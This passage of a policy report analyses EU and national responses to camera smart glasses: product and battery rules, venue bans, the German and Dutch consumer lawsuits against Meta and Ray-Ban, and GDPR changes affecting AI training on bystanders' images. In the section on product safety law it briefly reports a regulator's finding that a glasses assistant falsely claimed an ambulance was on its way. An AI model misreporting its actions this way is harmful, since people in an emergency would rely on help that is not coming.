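Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This also applies to products they sold before that date. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers may then not launch products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must choose secure default settings and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

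For owners of cheap smart glasses, the updates may be the most valuable part, because a company that sells a pair for under €100 has little reason to keep fixing the software after the sale.

Products must also process only the data they need for their intended purpose. That could help bystanders, for example if an authority decided that an assistant can identify a building without receiving images of the faces in front of it. But the Act is mainly about keeping intruders out, so it is unlikely to stop a wearer who covers the recording light on his own glasses.

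#### The rule on removable batteries

From 18 February 2027, the EU's Batteries Regulation will require manufacturers of most portable devices to let users remove and replace the battery themselves. This is difficult in a thin pair of glasses. The exemption the Commission granted in July 2026 lets manufacturers keep the battery sealed inside.

The rule is meant to make products last longer and reduce waste, so the exemption doesn't weaken any privacy requirement. But it could be expensive for wearers, because an owner with prescription lenses may have to replace the whole pair when a sealed battery wears out.

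A removable battery might also have helped bystanders a little. For example, a customer who needs glasses to see could have left the battery at a sauna's reception desk and kept the glasses on.

### Who can order a product off the market

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities that check whether products meet these rules. For radio equipment, Germany's authority is the Federal Network Agency, and the Dutch one is the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), which is separate from the AP.

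If such an authority finds that a pair of glasses breaks the Radio Equipment Directive, it normally tells the manufacturer to correct the fault by a deadline. If the manufacturer does not, the authority can restrict sales, withdraw the product from shops or recall pairs already sold. It then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other member states must take similar action, so a finding in one country can take a model off the market across the EU. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

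A faulty product can go back on sale once the manufacturer has repaired it. For a security weakness, a software update might be enough, and the glasses would return to the market with the same camera and light.

#### Why the Dutch authority left the glasses on sale

Bits of Freedom thinks the AP should have demanded an immediate recall instead of only advising people not to buy smart glasses. The AP had said in September that filming other people with them is almost always prohibited. Bits of Freedom had warned about opticians selling them a year earlier and called on the AP to act before the glasses became too normal. It says a majority of the Dutch lower house also wants them gone.

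The product authorities, not the AP, decide on recalls, but this division of powers makes little difference to a woman someone has filmed.

Still, "almost always prohibited" refers only to filming other people. A wearer can legally film an empty beach, take a phone call or translate a menu. A recall would need a legal basis in product law, and the security weakness looks like a more promising basis than bystanders' privacy. The AP could give the RDI the names of the affected models, even if it doesn't want to publish them.

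General product safety law could be another route. It protects people's health and safety, so it is a poor fit for secret filming. It fits much better with another of the AP's findings, that an assistant claimed an ambulance was coming when nobody had called one.

### Shops and venues that acted themselves

Shops can stop selling the glasses without waiting for an authority to act. Hans Anders dropped the Ray-Ban Metas from its Dutch and Belgian shops a month before the AP published its test results. Bits of Freedom says other opticians have decided to stop selling them too.

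This makes the glasses a little harder to buy and shows customers that a mainstream retailer has doubts about them. It does little more, because anyone can order a pair online. EssilorLuxottica's own chains also have little reason to follow the retailer's example. In Germany, the criminal complaint gives independent opticians another reason to drop the glasses, even if it never leads to a trial.

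Venues can ban the glasses on their premises even if the glasses remain legal. Dutch music venues and saunas have done so in their house rules. A ban in a sauna inconveniences almost nobody, since hardly anybody has a good reason to wear a camera there. The case for a ban is less clear at a concert, because the person next to the wearer may be filming with a phone.

Hamburg's state parliament wants similar rules for public facilities. On 2 September, it adopted a motion calling for bans on smart glasses in swimming pools and on the city's public transport, Soares reports. The motion is a political demand and did not by itself ban the glasses in either place.

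A ban is easy to justify and fairly practical at swimming pools, which have an entrance, attendants and a lot of people in swimwear. On a full train, staff can't inspect every pair of glasses, and many passengers need theirs to see. Blind passengers may also need smart glasses most on public transport, to read out the number of an approaching bus or help them find the right exit. Hamburg could allow assistive use, but then other passengers would have to guess who qualifies.

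Banning the glasses on trains might still be useful even if staff rarely enforce the ban. A woman who notices the man opposite filming her could point to a rule instead of arguing with him about data protection law, though the ban wouldn't help her if she didn't notice.

### Would other hidden cameras remain on sale?

People who want to film secretly had plenty of equipment before smart glasses, Markeviciute objects in *Meta smart glasses ban ignores Europe's wider surveillance threat* (2026), a Euronews opinion piece about HateAid's complaint. If Germany banned Meta's glasses, a determined voyeur could buy something cheaper. The title of the article's Spanish version adds that Amazon still sells spy clocks.

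Germany's ban on disguised recording devices applies to all brands and isn't limited to glasses. It also covers a clock that secretly films people and sends the video over Wi-Fi. The agency has found hidden cameras in toothbrush holders, a flower basket, an electric shaver and Japanese beckoning cats, and considers such devices illegal. Applying section 8 to smart glasses would end an apparent exception for a famous brand rather than create a special rule against it.

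But the same list supports Markeviciute's point about enforcement. The agency keeps finding new devices because people keep selling them despite the ban. The agency's test also excludes cameras that only save to a memory card, including some cheap camera glasses.

Smart glasses are still different from most of these gadgets. A spy clock films one room from a shelf, whereas someone wearing smart glasses can follow a shop worker into a lift or film her face to face while she talks. Anyone who buys a spy clock is also looking for a hidden camera, but someone can buy smart glasses for music or holiday videos and only later be tempted to film strangers. Making the glasses harder to buy would do little to stop determined voyeurs, but it could stop some of these other buyers from filming strangers.

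Markeviciute also argues that the underlying problem is older than the glasses. She cites a 2025 report by the Economist Intelligence Unit, according to which only one in four women report online abuse, 14 per cent report it to law enforcement, and 78 per cent don't know what they can do about it. These figures are a good reason to improve policing and support for victims, but policing alone is not enough. A rule on use has little effect if so few victims go to the police, whereas a product rule works without a complaint from the person in the video.

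Her point about national differences is harder to answer, because Germany restricts filming individuals in public more than many other EU countries, which often allow people to film passers-by unless the purpose is malicious or commercial. A German ban might seem excessive elsewhere. Countries could agree more easily on a clearer recording light, since it doesn't prevent anyone from filming openly.

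The objection is strongest against a ban that applies only to Meta. If Meta's glasses were banned and pairs under €100 stayed on sale, some buyers would switch to the cheaper ones. Meta has an office in Dublin, a reputation to protect and enough money to redesign the light. An anonymous seller on an online marketplace may have none of these, and can offer the same glasses under another name a week after an authority removes them.

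## Consumer organisations in court

By late November 2026, the German and Dutch authorities had left Meta's glasses on sale, and two BEUC members had gone to court. On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced that it had sued the company behind Ray-Ban. Two days later, the Dutch Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, asked a court in Amsterdam to stop sales of the glasses in the Netherlands. The two foundations are not members of BEUC, and neither is HateAid, which filed the German criminal complaint. BEUC itself is not a party to either case.

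### Why an organisation can sue when no bystander does

Most bystanders never learn that someone filmed them. A woman who does find out could sue the wearer if she knew his name, but suing Meta would be much harder. She would have to pay a lawyer and show that Meta had received her picture, and she might win very little. vzbv's *Verbraucherpolitik kompakt* (2023) points out that even people who know exactly what a company owes them may be reluctant to sue over a small sum.

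The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations sue in their own name for an injunction, which is a court order to stop an unlawful practice, or for redress such as compensation. To get an injunction, an organisation doesn't have to find a consumer who lost money or show that the company broke the law on purpose. Compensation takes more work because the court has to establish who is owed what. Associations in Germany could not win payments directly for consumers until 2023.

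Consumer law mainly protects people who buy things, and a bystander has bought nothing from Meta. Data protection law fills much of this gap, and vzbv helped to establish that consumer organisations can enforce it. vzbv had sued Facebook over online games whose players were given too little information in 2012 about what would happen to their data. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that national law may let consumer organisations sue without a request from anyone affected and without identifying particular victims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for vzbv in 2025.

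An organisation that sues on victims' behalf also spares them the publicity of a lawsuit. A woman who doesn't want her family to find a video of her may also want to keep her name out of a court file. In the American case against Meta, named plaintiffs represent a class of people. One of the lawyers, Clarkson, told Fortune (2026) that "many people" who had never bought the glasses had contacted the legal team.

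Compensation cases can take years. Data Privacy Stichting, a Dutch foundation supported by the Consumentenbond, sued Meta in December 2019 and obtained a declaration in March 2023 that Facebook had acted unlawfully. It has since had to bring another case building on that judgment. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a Dutch collective action over breast implants in which the court took 14 months just to accept that a foundation could represent the women.

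Dutch summary proceedings are much faster. A judge hears an urgent request, usually without calling experts, and gives a provisional ruling within weeks. Offlimits had already used them against the social network X and Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok. It issued its summons on 24 February 2026, and 30 days later Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), the city's district court, banned the two from generating and distributing child sexual abuse material and fake images of people undressed.

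Consumer organisations also lose cases. In 2025, a Cologne court rejected an urgent request from the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia to stop Meta from training AI on public posts.

### vzbv's case against Ray-Ban

vzbv filed its suit at the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, which also covers the German case. The defendant is Luxottica, the part of EssilorLuxottica behind the Ray-Ban brand. German law sends this type of suit straight to a higher regional court, so the case skips the level at which most large civil claims start.

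In its complaint about Ray-Ban's online shop, vzbv argues that the shop fails to tell customers before they buy that they may be legally responsible when the glasses collect data about other people. A customer who films strangers and posts the video is a controller under the GDPR, with duties that few buyers would expect.

EU rules on unfair commercial practices ban misleading omissions. A seller breaks the rules by leaving out information that the average customer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to make that customer buy something they otherwise would not. vzbv therefore has to persuade the judges that the legal risk is important enough to affect purchases.

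The argument is a good one. In the CNIL's survey, most people who wanted a pair expected to use the camera. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* that, according to the Dutch data protection authority (AP), wearers may not share images from the glasses unless everyone pictured has given permission. A shopper who learned this at the checkout might well decide against the glasses and keep using a phone.

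Ray-Ban could reply that nobody gives phone buyers such a warning, and that adults know they can't film whomever they like. It could also argue that lawyers disagree about when a wearer becomes a data controller. On the EDPB's reading, for example, a customer who only sends videos to friends is exempt. But vzbv argues only that buyers *may* be responsible, which is true on every reading. The comparison with phones is the better defence, though it is weaker for glasses marketed as a way to film without holding anything up.

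vzbv is asking for an injunction and not for compensation. If it wins, Ray-Ban will have to stop selling the glasses online without the missing information, which it could probably add in a paragraph. Nobody would get a refund, and the glasses would stay the same.

Such a warning could even suit the manufacturer, which could later blame a wearer for ignoring it. vzbv seems aware of this danger. Its head, Ramona Pop, says that manufacturers must design products that people can use without breaking data protection rules or violating other people's rights. The suit against Ray-Ban does not seek a court order requiring such designs.

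### vzbv's proceedings against Meta

vzbv has two complaints about Meta. It considers the company's advertising for the glasses misleading, and it says the recording light does not tell people in public that the glasses are collecting their data. Pop calls it a "tiny white blinking light just a few millimetres in size".

The status of these proceedings is not entirely clear. According to the headline of vzbv's press release, the federation is suing both companies. But Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026), an AFP report, reports that vzbv had sued only the Ray-Ban manufacturer and was still planning to sue Meta. In early December, there was no sign that it had filed the second suit.

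Both companies had already received a warning letter, the usual first step in German disputes of this kind. The sender describes the alleged breach and asks the company to sign a declaration that it will stop, normally with a promise to pay a penalty if it repeats the breach. Signing would have settled the matter out of court, but neither company did. Neither was immediately available for comment to AFP, so their arguments are not yet public.

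The effect of a win against Meta would depend on which law the court applied to the glasses' warning light. If the court found only that Meta's advertising exaggerates how well the light works, Meta could change the advertisements and keep the light as it is. If the court found that the light fails to inform bystanders as the GDPR requires, Meta would have to improve the warning or stop collecting some of the data.

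vzbv has strong evidence on the light from the Hamburg authority's tests and HateAid's survey. For the claim about advertising, vzbv needs something more specific, namely a statement by Meta that the evidence contradicts.

### From a call for a European ban to an Amsterdam court

The Consumentenbond first sought a European ban on the Ray-Ban Metas in their current form, which it called for on 10 September after testing the glasses itself. But the Dutch cabinet said the same month that it saw no reason for a general ban on camera glasses, and the AP has said that an outright ban is not the solution.

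Meanwhile, two other organisations, Offlimits and The Firewall, were preparing a case. Offlimits works against online sexual abuse, and The Firewall reports on large technology companies and campaigns against them. Around the end of September, their lawyers demanded that Meta withdraw the glasses from sale in the Netherlands or face legal action, according to *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026). Meta did not respond. In mid-October the two foundations announced that they planned to sue, and by the November hearing the Consumentenbond had joined them.

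A Dutch court can't impose the European ban the Consumentenbond wanted in September. But a judge, unlike the Commission, has to answer a request, and does so quickly. The Consumentenbond's test is also useful in a case against Meta because the organisation named the glasses it tested, which the AP did not do in its own tests.

The Amsterdam District Court heard two cases together on 26 November, according to The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*. The defendants were Meta and EssilorLuxottica, and The Firewall's Eric Smit expected them to have nine lawyers. Nine organisations support the claimants, among them Bits of Freedom and the Dutch journalists' union. The public could watch the hearing online.

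### What the Dutch groups want from the judge

Soares lists three demands: a halt to sales, changes to glasses people already own, and a ban on Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The groups argue that the recording light is not always visible and that wearers can film people covertly in intimate situations. In 2025, for example, a man was caught filming women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam, and several music venues then banned the glasses.

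The groups say that the glasses breach European privacy law because they let wearers record people without their knowing consent, as Madata.GR's *Ολλανδικές οργανώσεις ζητούν την απαγόρευση των «έξυπνων» γυαλιών AI της Meta* (2026) reports. Offlimits and The Firewall also cite Dutch criminal laws against filming or photographing people without consent.

Meta told the court that the glasses are not designed for secret filming and that it can't be held responsible for misuse. It also argued that politicians or the regulator should decide on a ban. These arguments are much stronger against some of the demands than against others.

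#### A halt to sales

Meta's defence is strongest against a ban. The wearer, not Meta, commits the crime of filming someone secretly, and most wearers don't do it. The cabinet and the AP have both considered a ban and decided against one, so a judge who imposed one after a single hearing would be overruling them on a question of policy.

Smit sees the design as proof of bad intent. He argues that nobody would hide a lens in a classic Ray-Ban frame except to film people secretly, and that Meta had learned from Google Glass, whose visible camera made its wearers unpopular. A more innocent explanation is that few people want to wear odd-looking glasses. He also writes that Meta immediately uploads the pictures and sound to its cloud, which is true of questions to the assistant but not of ordinary photos.

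However, the groups don't need to prove bad intent. Dutch law can hold someone liable for carelessly creating a danger, even if another person's mistake triggers the accident. In the classic case, from 1965, a delivery man left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court considered how likely an accident was, how serious it could be and how hard it would have been to prevent.

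If the judge in Amsterdam reasoned similarly, the quality of the recording light would become central. Meta knows that some men use the glasses to film women, and the AP's tests showed that better protection is possible. But a man who covers the light does so on purpose, and judges are more reluctant to blame a manufacturer for someone else's deliberate act than for an accident.

The misuse argument is weak when the light fails in ordinary use. For example, Meta intends wearers to ask the assistant about their surroundings, but the light on the second-generation glasses stays off when they do.

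#### Changes to glasses already sold

A halt to sales would not affect the pairs people in the Netherlands already own, so the groups also want Meta to change those. Meta could do some of this with a software update that switches on the light whenever the assistant uses the camera and checks throughout a video, not only at the start, that nothing is blocking the light.

A software update can't make the light bigger, change its colour or move it to where a person beside the wearer could see it. If the judge found these faults decisive, Meta might have to recall the glasses or disable the camera. Either would be harsh on a blind owner, though the judge could make an exception.

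A demand that Meta repair the faults is easier to defend than a ban because it leaves the rest of the product alone. It also makes it harder for Meta to argue that the matter belongs to politicians, since judges often order companies to repair something that harms others. But the order would have to be precise, because "make the light clearly visible" would invite another dispute about what counts as clear.

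#### No AI training on people in the Netherlands

Meta cannot shift responsibility for AI training to wearers, because Meta decides what to train its models on. The judge must decide whether Meta has a legal ground under the GDPR to use pictures of people who never agreed to that use. The EDPB considers such a ground particularly difficult to demonstrate for bystanders.

Meta's best precedent is the Cologne decision, but that concerned public posts and is of limited use against claims by bystanders. Although the Irish authority leads the supervision of Meta, the GDPR lets people sue a company in the courts of the country where they live. This demand probably has the firmest legal basis of the three.

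It would be awkward to carry out, since Meta usually doesn't know who is in a picture or where they live. The simplest solution would be to exclude everything the glasses record in the Netherlands. This would protect foreign visitors to the country but not Dutch residents travelling abroad.

By early December, the court had not ruled. Soares expects a decision by 24 December.

### What a win would change

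The cases would help different people, and the orders that would do most for bystanders are all in the Dutch one.

| Possible order | For bystanders | For buyers and wearers | In other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban must inform buyers (Berlin) | Some wearers may film less | They learn of the legal risk before they pay | Other consumer organisations can use the same EU rules |
| Meta must correct its advertising (planned German suit) | Little change | They get a more accurate idea of what the light does | Other consumer organisations can use the same EU rules |
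| Sales must stop (Amsterdam) | They meet fewer new pairs | They have to buy another brand or shop abroad | No direct effect |
| Meta must change existing glasses (Amsterdam) | They get a clearer warning | They may lose some functions | Meta could release the same update elsewhere |
| Meta may not train AI on the recordings (Amsterdam) | Their pictures stay out of its models | Almost no change | No direct effect |

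Earlier Dutch rulings suggest that an order from Amsterdam would apply only in the Netherlands. The ban on Grok's undressed images protects people who live in the country and covers images made or distributed there. Bits of Freedom won an order requiring Meta to offer a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but only to users in the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

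Even so, Meta might prefer one design for the whole of Europe to a special Dutch one, because making two versions of a frame costs money. That would likely apply to a better recording light. AI training is different, since Meta can exclude one country's data and keep using the rest.

A German win would probably be easier to copy. The rules on misleading customers are largely the same throughout the EU, so any BEUC member could bring vzbv's argument before a court in its own country. The Berlin court could also ask the EU Court of Justice when wearers are controllers, or how much a shop has to tell them. Courts in every member state would have to follow the answer, though it could take well over a year. An interim ruling from Amsterdam would not bind courts in other member states, even if it had a dramatic effect in Dutch shops.

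Any victory might also be temporary. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on the chronological feed five months after Bits of Freedom had won in the lower court, and Meta said it would challenge that ruling too. Smit believes Meta treats breaking the law as a calculated business risk. That is a little too cynical in this case, because Meta complied with the order on the feed while appealing it.

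If the Dutch groups lose, they can appeal or start full proceedings, where a court would have time to appoint an expert to test the glasses. A judge could reject a sales ban as too drastic and still grant one of the narrower demands. A ruling that allowed sales but required the light to come on whenever the camera does would warn bystanders that the camera is on, which the AP's advice not to buy the glasses does not do.

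## What EU institutions and governments are doing

BEUC wrote to Virkkunen, McGrath and Talus to ask for a risk assessment and stronger safeguards. They could act for the whole EU, while judges in Amsterdam and Berlin can only decide the cases in front of them. By early December 2026, six weeks after BEUC wrote, no reply had become public, though the three may have answered privately.

### Who could meet BEUC's requests

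The risk assessment would be the easiest request to meet, because the Commission can order a study without anyone's approval. The EDPB has begun this work with Bruna's interviews, but nobody has measured how often bystanders notice a recording light or how many pictures of strangers end up on company servers. The Commission could pay for a test of how often people notice the light and ask manufacturers about the pictures.

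The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) can issue guidance by itself and began to do so in October. According to B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026), the board also wants public campaigns that teach people what smart glasses look like and how they process data.

Informal pressure has changed the hardware before. *Smart glasses are not smart* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that after the Irish and Italian authorities raised concerns about Meta's first glasses in 2021, the model Meta announced two years later had a bigger, blinking light that the Irish regulator had recommended. The Hamburg authority nevertheless found that generation's light practically invisible outdoors.

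The Commission could also ask the European standards bodies to specify how bright a recording light must be, from which angles it must be visible, and how often the glasses must check that nothing is covering it. Such standards are normally voluntary, though manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow one that helps them prove they comply with a law. But the Radio Equipment Directive protects the privacy of users and subscribers, not bystanders, so a standard for the light would have little legal force unless the EU changed the directive.

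The GDPR also empowers the Commission to introduce standardised icons that show how a controller uses people's data. An icon beside the lens would be easier to understand than a white dot, though a manufacturer that isn't a controller would have no duty to use it.

To create a new legal duty, the Commission has to propose a law, and both Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have to agree to it. This can take months or years. The GDPR took more than four years to adopt and another two to take effect. The amendments that postponed deadlines in the AI Act were in force by July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed them.

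Yves Jeanrenaud, who developed the detection app Nearby Glasses, told O'Regan, "I didn't want to wait for the EU or national regulators". The app took him far less time than a product rule would take, though it can't do what a rule could. By June, people had downloaded it more than 120,000 times.

The Commission showed that it can act quickly on smart glasses when it exempted them from the removable-battery rule in July. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had criticised the rule at a Meta event in Brussels, but the timing doesn't prove that he influenced the decision. Acting on recording lights would be harder, because the battery law already allowed the Commission to make exceptions, while no existing law gives it a similar power over the lights.

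### The questions in Parliament and McGrath's answer

On 4 March, after the Swedish reports about reviewers in Nairobi, 35 members of the European Parliament submitted a question to the Commission. Most were Social Democrats, led by the Swede Adnan Dibrani, but they included liberals, Greens and members of the Left. According to the text published by the Parliament, they asked what concrete action the Commission would take with national authorities to make Meta comply with the GDPR, and whether it would commit to a comprehensive assessment of the privacy risks of any changes to that law.

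McGrath replied that enforcing the GDPR "lies with the national data protection authorities and courts". He is right about the law, since the Commission can't fine Meta under the GDPR, inspect its servers or order it to delete a picture. In Meta's case, enforcement is mainly up to the Irish data protection authority.

But McGrath's answer leaves out that the Commission can take a member state to the EU Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law, and can propose changes where the law has gaps. A member of Parliament who asks about smart glasses presumably knows that he is not a regulator and wants to hear whether he thinks the law is good enough.

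Three MEPs from the liberal group Renew Europe raised the issue again on 4 June, when the group sent a question about women filmed to promote dating coaching. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, from Slovakia, said many people didn't know where the legal boundaries were, and called for guidance from the Commission and the EDPB. Abir Al-Sahlani, from Sweden, pointed out that the Swedish authority had issued guidance in March and the French authority had issued an action plan in May, and argued for a coordinated approach. *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) includes both MEPs' comments.

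The EDPB's October statement gave them a good part of what they wanted, since it explains how the GDPR applies and represents the common view of all the national authorities. But Cifrová Ostrihoňová had also told O'Regan that she wanted "some kind of stop" to products that invade privacy or that men can use against women, and guidance can't provide that.

On 2 September, journalists asked the Commission whether it intended to legislate. According to Cuomo's *“Smart glasses”* (2026), Commission spokesman Markus Lammert replied that the EU "already has a robust legal framework" in the AI Act and the GDPR, and that data protection authorities were responsible for enforcing the GDPR. So the Commission had given much the same answer twice before BEUC wrote to it.

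### Five governments and Virkkunen

The governments of Germany, France, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands want the EU to agree a coordinated position on smart glasses. Soares reports that they cite facial recognition, gender violence and gaps in the protection of bystanders. The reference to gaps implies that enforcing the current rules would not be enough.

A coordinated position is weaker than a law, but it would be useful because the same glasses are sold in all five countries, whose authorities give wearers different advice. Manufacturers would also find it cheaper to meet one European requirement for the recording light than five national ones, so they might welcome a common rule even though they would not have asked for one.

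The five countries have just over half of the EU's population, which is more than enough to block a law. They can't pass one on their own, because that normally takes 15 of the 27 governments representing 65 per cent of the population.

When Virkkunen spoke to ministers in the week of 30 November, she accepted that safeguards were necessary but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

Several points support her position. The GDPR applies regardless of the technology, and the EDPB concluded under existing law that makers can't leave their duties to wearers. No authority has yet tested the law in a binding decision on Meta's current glasses, and it would be odd to call it inadequate before anybody has tried to enforce it. A new law written for today's glasses could also be out of date by the time it applied.

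Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, partly agrees. He told O'Regan that the law is clear in principle, because people can't meaningfully consent when somebody films them this way. He thinks the authorities have "not been bold enough yet" and should use all their tools, if only to find out whether the law is adequate. Eric Leijonram, who heads Sweden's data protection authority, wants a public discussion about whether such filming is acceptable and whether other people can tell when it happens.

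Meta also points to an existing safeguard. It told O'Regan that its glasses, unlike phones, have a light that comes on when someone prompts them to take a photo or video "that will be saved to their gallery". That wording doesn't cover a picture taken only to answer a question, and the Hamburg authority found that the light on the second-generation glasses stays off in that case.

The American government wants Europe to regulate with restraint for economic reasons. Puzder urged Europe's regulators to be more like "business facilitators" and said this meant "allowing businesses to grow", not giving up regulation. A brighter light would not stop Meta from growing, though many Europeans would agree with his general point. Meta accepted a bigger light in 2023 and stayed in the market.

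Virkkunen's confidence is least convincing on facial recognition that runs entirely on a wearer's own phone, where no amount of enforcement may help. The existing rules are strongest on AI training, because the GDPR makes it hard to justify using pictures of bystanders. But the Commission proposed changing those rules a year before Virkkunen spoke.

### Norway and other national measures

Norway has no vote on EU laws, but it applies many of them, including the GDPR, through the European Economic Area. It is considering a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and its digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, has announced an expert panel on technologies that combine cameras, microphones and AI, according to *Norway Considers Banning Facial Recognition on Smart Glasses in Public Spaces*.

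None of these announcements has become a rule yet. An expert panel may be a sensible way to draft a law on smart glasses that doesn't also ban phones, or it may be a way to postpone the decision.

A Norwegian ban could probably coexist with the GDPR, which lets countries add their own limits on the use of biometric data. A ban on selling glasses with facial recognition would also raise trade questions, because Norway, like Germany, generally has to notify other countries of new technical rules. As consumer advocates point out, banning facial recognition would not stop wearers from secretly filming people, so it would not have made most of the women in the French and British cases safer.

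Other measures have been narrower and faster. Gulf News' *‘Pervert glasses’ spark privacy backlash across Europe* (2026) reports that schools in Oslo have banned the glasses. In August, courts in England and Wales began requiring people to hand in Meta's glasses at the entrance and collect them when they leave. The concern is that someone might photograph a witness or record testimony. Courts are one of the few places where such a ban should work well, because they have security staff at the door and a strong reason to use them.

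National governments can also change criminal law and product law, as Germany's Bundesrat has asked the Bundestag to do. They can't rewrite the GDPR for their own country, so a government that wants stricter limits on AI training has to negotiate them at EU level.

### The Digital Fairness Act

BEUC's members might hope for help from the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission has been preparing. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. Even if the Commission kept to that date, the Act could not have applied to smart glasses in 2026, because Parliament and the Council would still have to negotiate the text.

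The Commission's 2025 consultation covered practices such as manipulative website design, addictive features, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Hidden cameras were not a main topic. A law on manipulative design could still help wearers, for example by banning delete buttons that leave voice recordings to be deleted separately in another menu. It would do less for bystanders, who never see these menus, so the data omnibus bill matters more for them.

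### The data omnibus and recordings of bystanders

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The omnibus is not yet law. It covers cookie banners and the reporting of cyber incidents, and two of its changes to the GDPR would directly affect footage from smart glasses.

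#### What counts as personal data

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Under its proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could identify them.

This could have mattered a great deal to bystanders, because an AI provider usually doesn't know the names of strangers in a picture. A small company could have argued that the GDPR did not protect those strangers from its own use of the picture. Meta would have found that argument harder to make, since it has billions of named accounts and had already built facial recognition software.

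White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the change and kept the existing definition. On this point, the Council's text protects bystanders better than the Commission's.

#### Legitimate interests and AI

The second change is a new article on AI, numbered 88c in the Commission's version and 88bis in the Council's. It would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests instead of consent when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system.

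In a paper explaining the proposal, the Council of the EU says the safeguards the Commission attached included more information for the people concerned and an unconditional right to object. A person could refuse without giving a reason, and the company would have to accept the refusal.

The governments changed their position on the new article. They explicitly opposed it in their second compromise, dated 15 April, but Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, proved premature. A June draft also left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By October, under the Irish presidency, the article was back, with a reference to the ordinary right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR instead of the unconditional right.

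The five countries that want a common position on smart glasses together had enough votes to block this text, but evidently not all of them used their votes to do so. The privacy group noyb says Germany, which is concerned about gaps in the protection of bystanders, supported it. That support doesn't strictly contradict Germany's concern, because a government can want both clearer recording lights and more AI development in Europe, but the text could make it easier to train AI on bystanders' pictures.

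#### One bystander's objection

Ines is waiting for a bus. A colleague in smart glasses asks the AI assistant which bus is coming, and the picture it takes shows her face. The company keeps the picture to train its AI. The next day, the colleague tells her about it and gives her the time and his account name, which would let the company find the picture. Ines has no special reason to object, except that she doesn't want to be in it.

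Under the current GDPR, Ines has to give grounds "relating to his or her particular situation" to object. Disliking the use of her picture may not be enough, whereas a woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong case. If Ines gives valid grounds, the company must stop using the picture unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. She can ask the company not to use the picture while it considers her objection.

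She can also complain that the company never had a legal ground for using her picture in training, which is a better argument and doesn't depend on her reasons. The EDPB considers legitimate interests particularly difficult to demonstrate in this situation. If the authority agrees with her, the company has to delete the picture.

Under the Commission's proposal, Ines could simply say no, and the company would have to stop. She would hardly need her argument about the legal ground, which would be weaker because the GDPR would now name AI training as a purpose for which a company may rely on legitimate interests.

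The Council's text would put her in the weaker position on both points. She would still have to explain her particular situation, and the company could cite the new article when she questioned its legal ground.

| | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal | Council's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for training on her picture | Legitimate interests possible, but hard to show for bystanders | The GDPR would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests | Same as in the Commission's proposal |
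| Does Ines need a reason to object? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, if it shows compelling reasons | No | Yes, if it shows compelling reasons |
| If the company has already trained a model on the picture | Traces may remain | Traces may remain | Traces may remain |

Soares writes that the Council's text could make it harder to object. That is true compared with the Commission's proposal. The right to object would stay about the same as under today's law, but the legal ground on which the company may use the picture would change.

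For most bystanders, the legal ground for using their pictures matters far more than the right to object, because they can't object to a picture they don't know about. Suppose one bystander in a thousand found out. An unconditional right to object would help that person, but the other 999 would still depend on whether the company was allowed to use their pictures without asking. Even the Commission's more generous version would therefore have done little for most of the people whom smart glasses record.

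#### The case for the change

Supporters say the new article mostly confirms what companies already do. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German explainer, points out that providers often base AI training on legitimate interests today, although this is legally disputed. The Cologne court that refused to stop Meta in 2025 accepted this basis for training on public posts.

According to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, data protection authorities have repeatedly accepted that legitimate interests can apply to AI, but until the GDPR states this, companies and their investors face a legal risk that foreign competitors don't. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister for foreign affairs and trade, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens’ rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance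 but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

This concern is partly justified. A developer who wants to build a better reading aid for blind Europeans needs pictures of European streets, bus stops and medicine boxes, and may give up if no lawyer can say whether collecting them is legal. However, there is less uncertainty about bystanders than about public posts, because the EDPB has already given its view on bystanders. Companies are probably bothered more by that view being unfavourable to them than by any lack of clarity.

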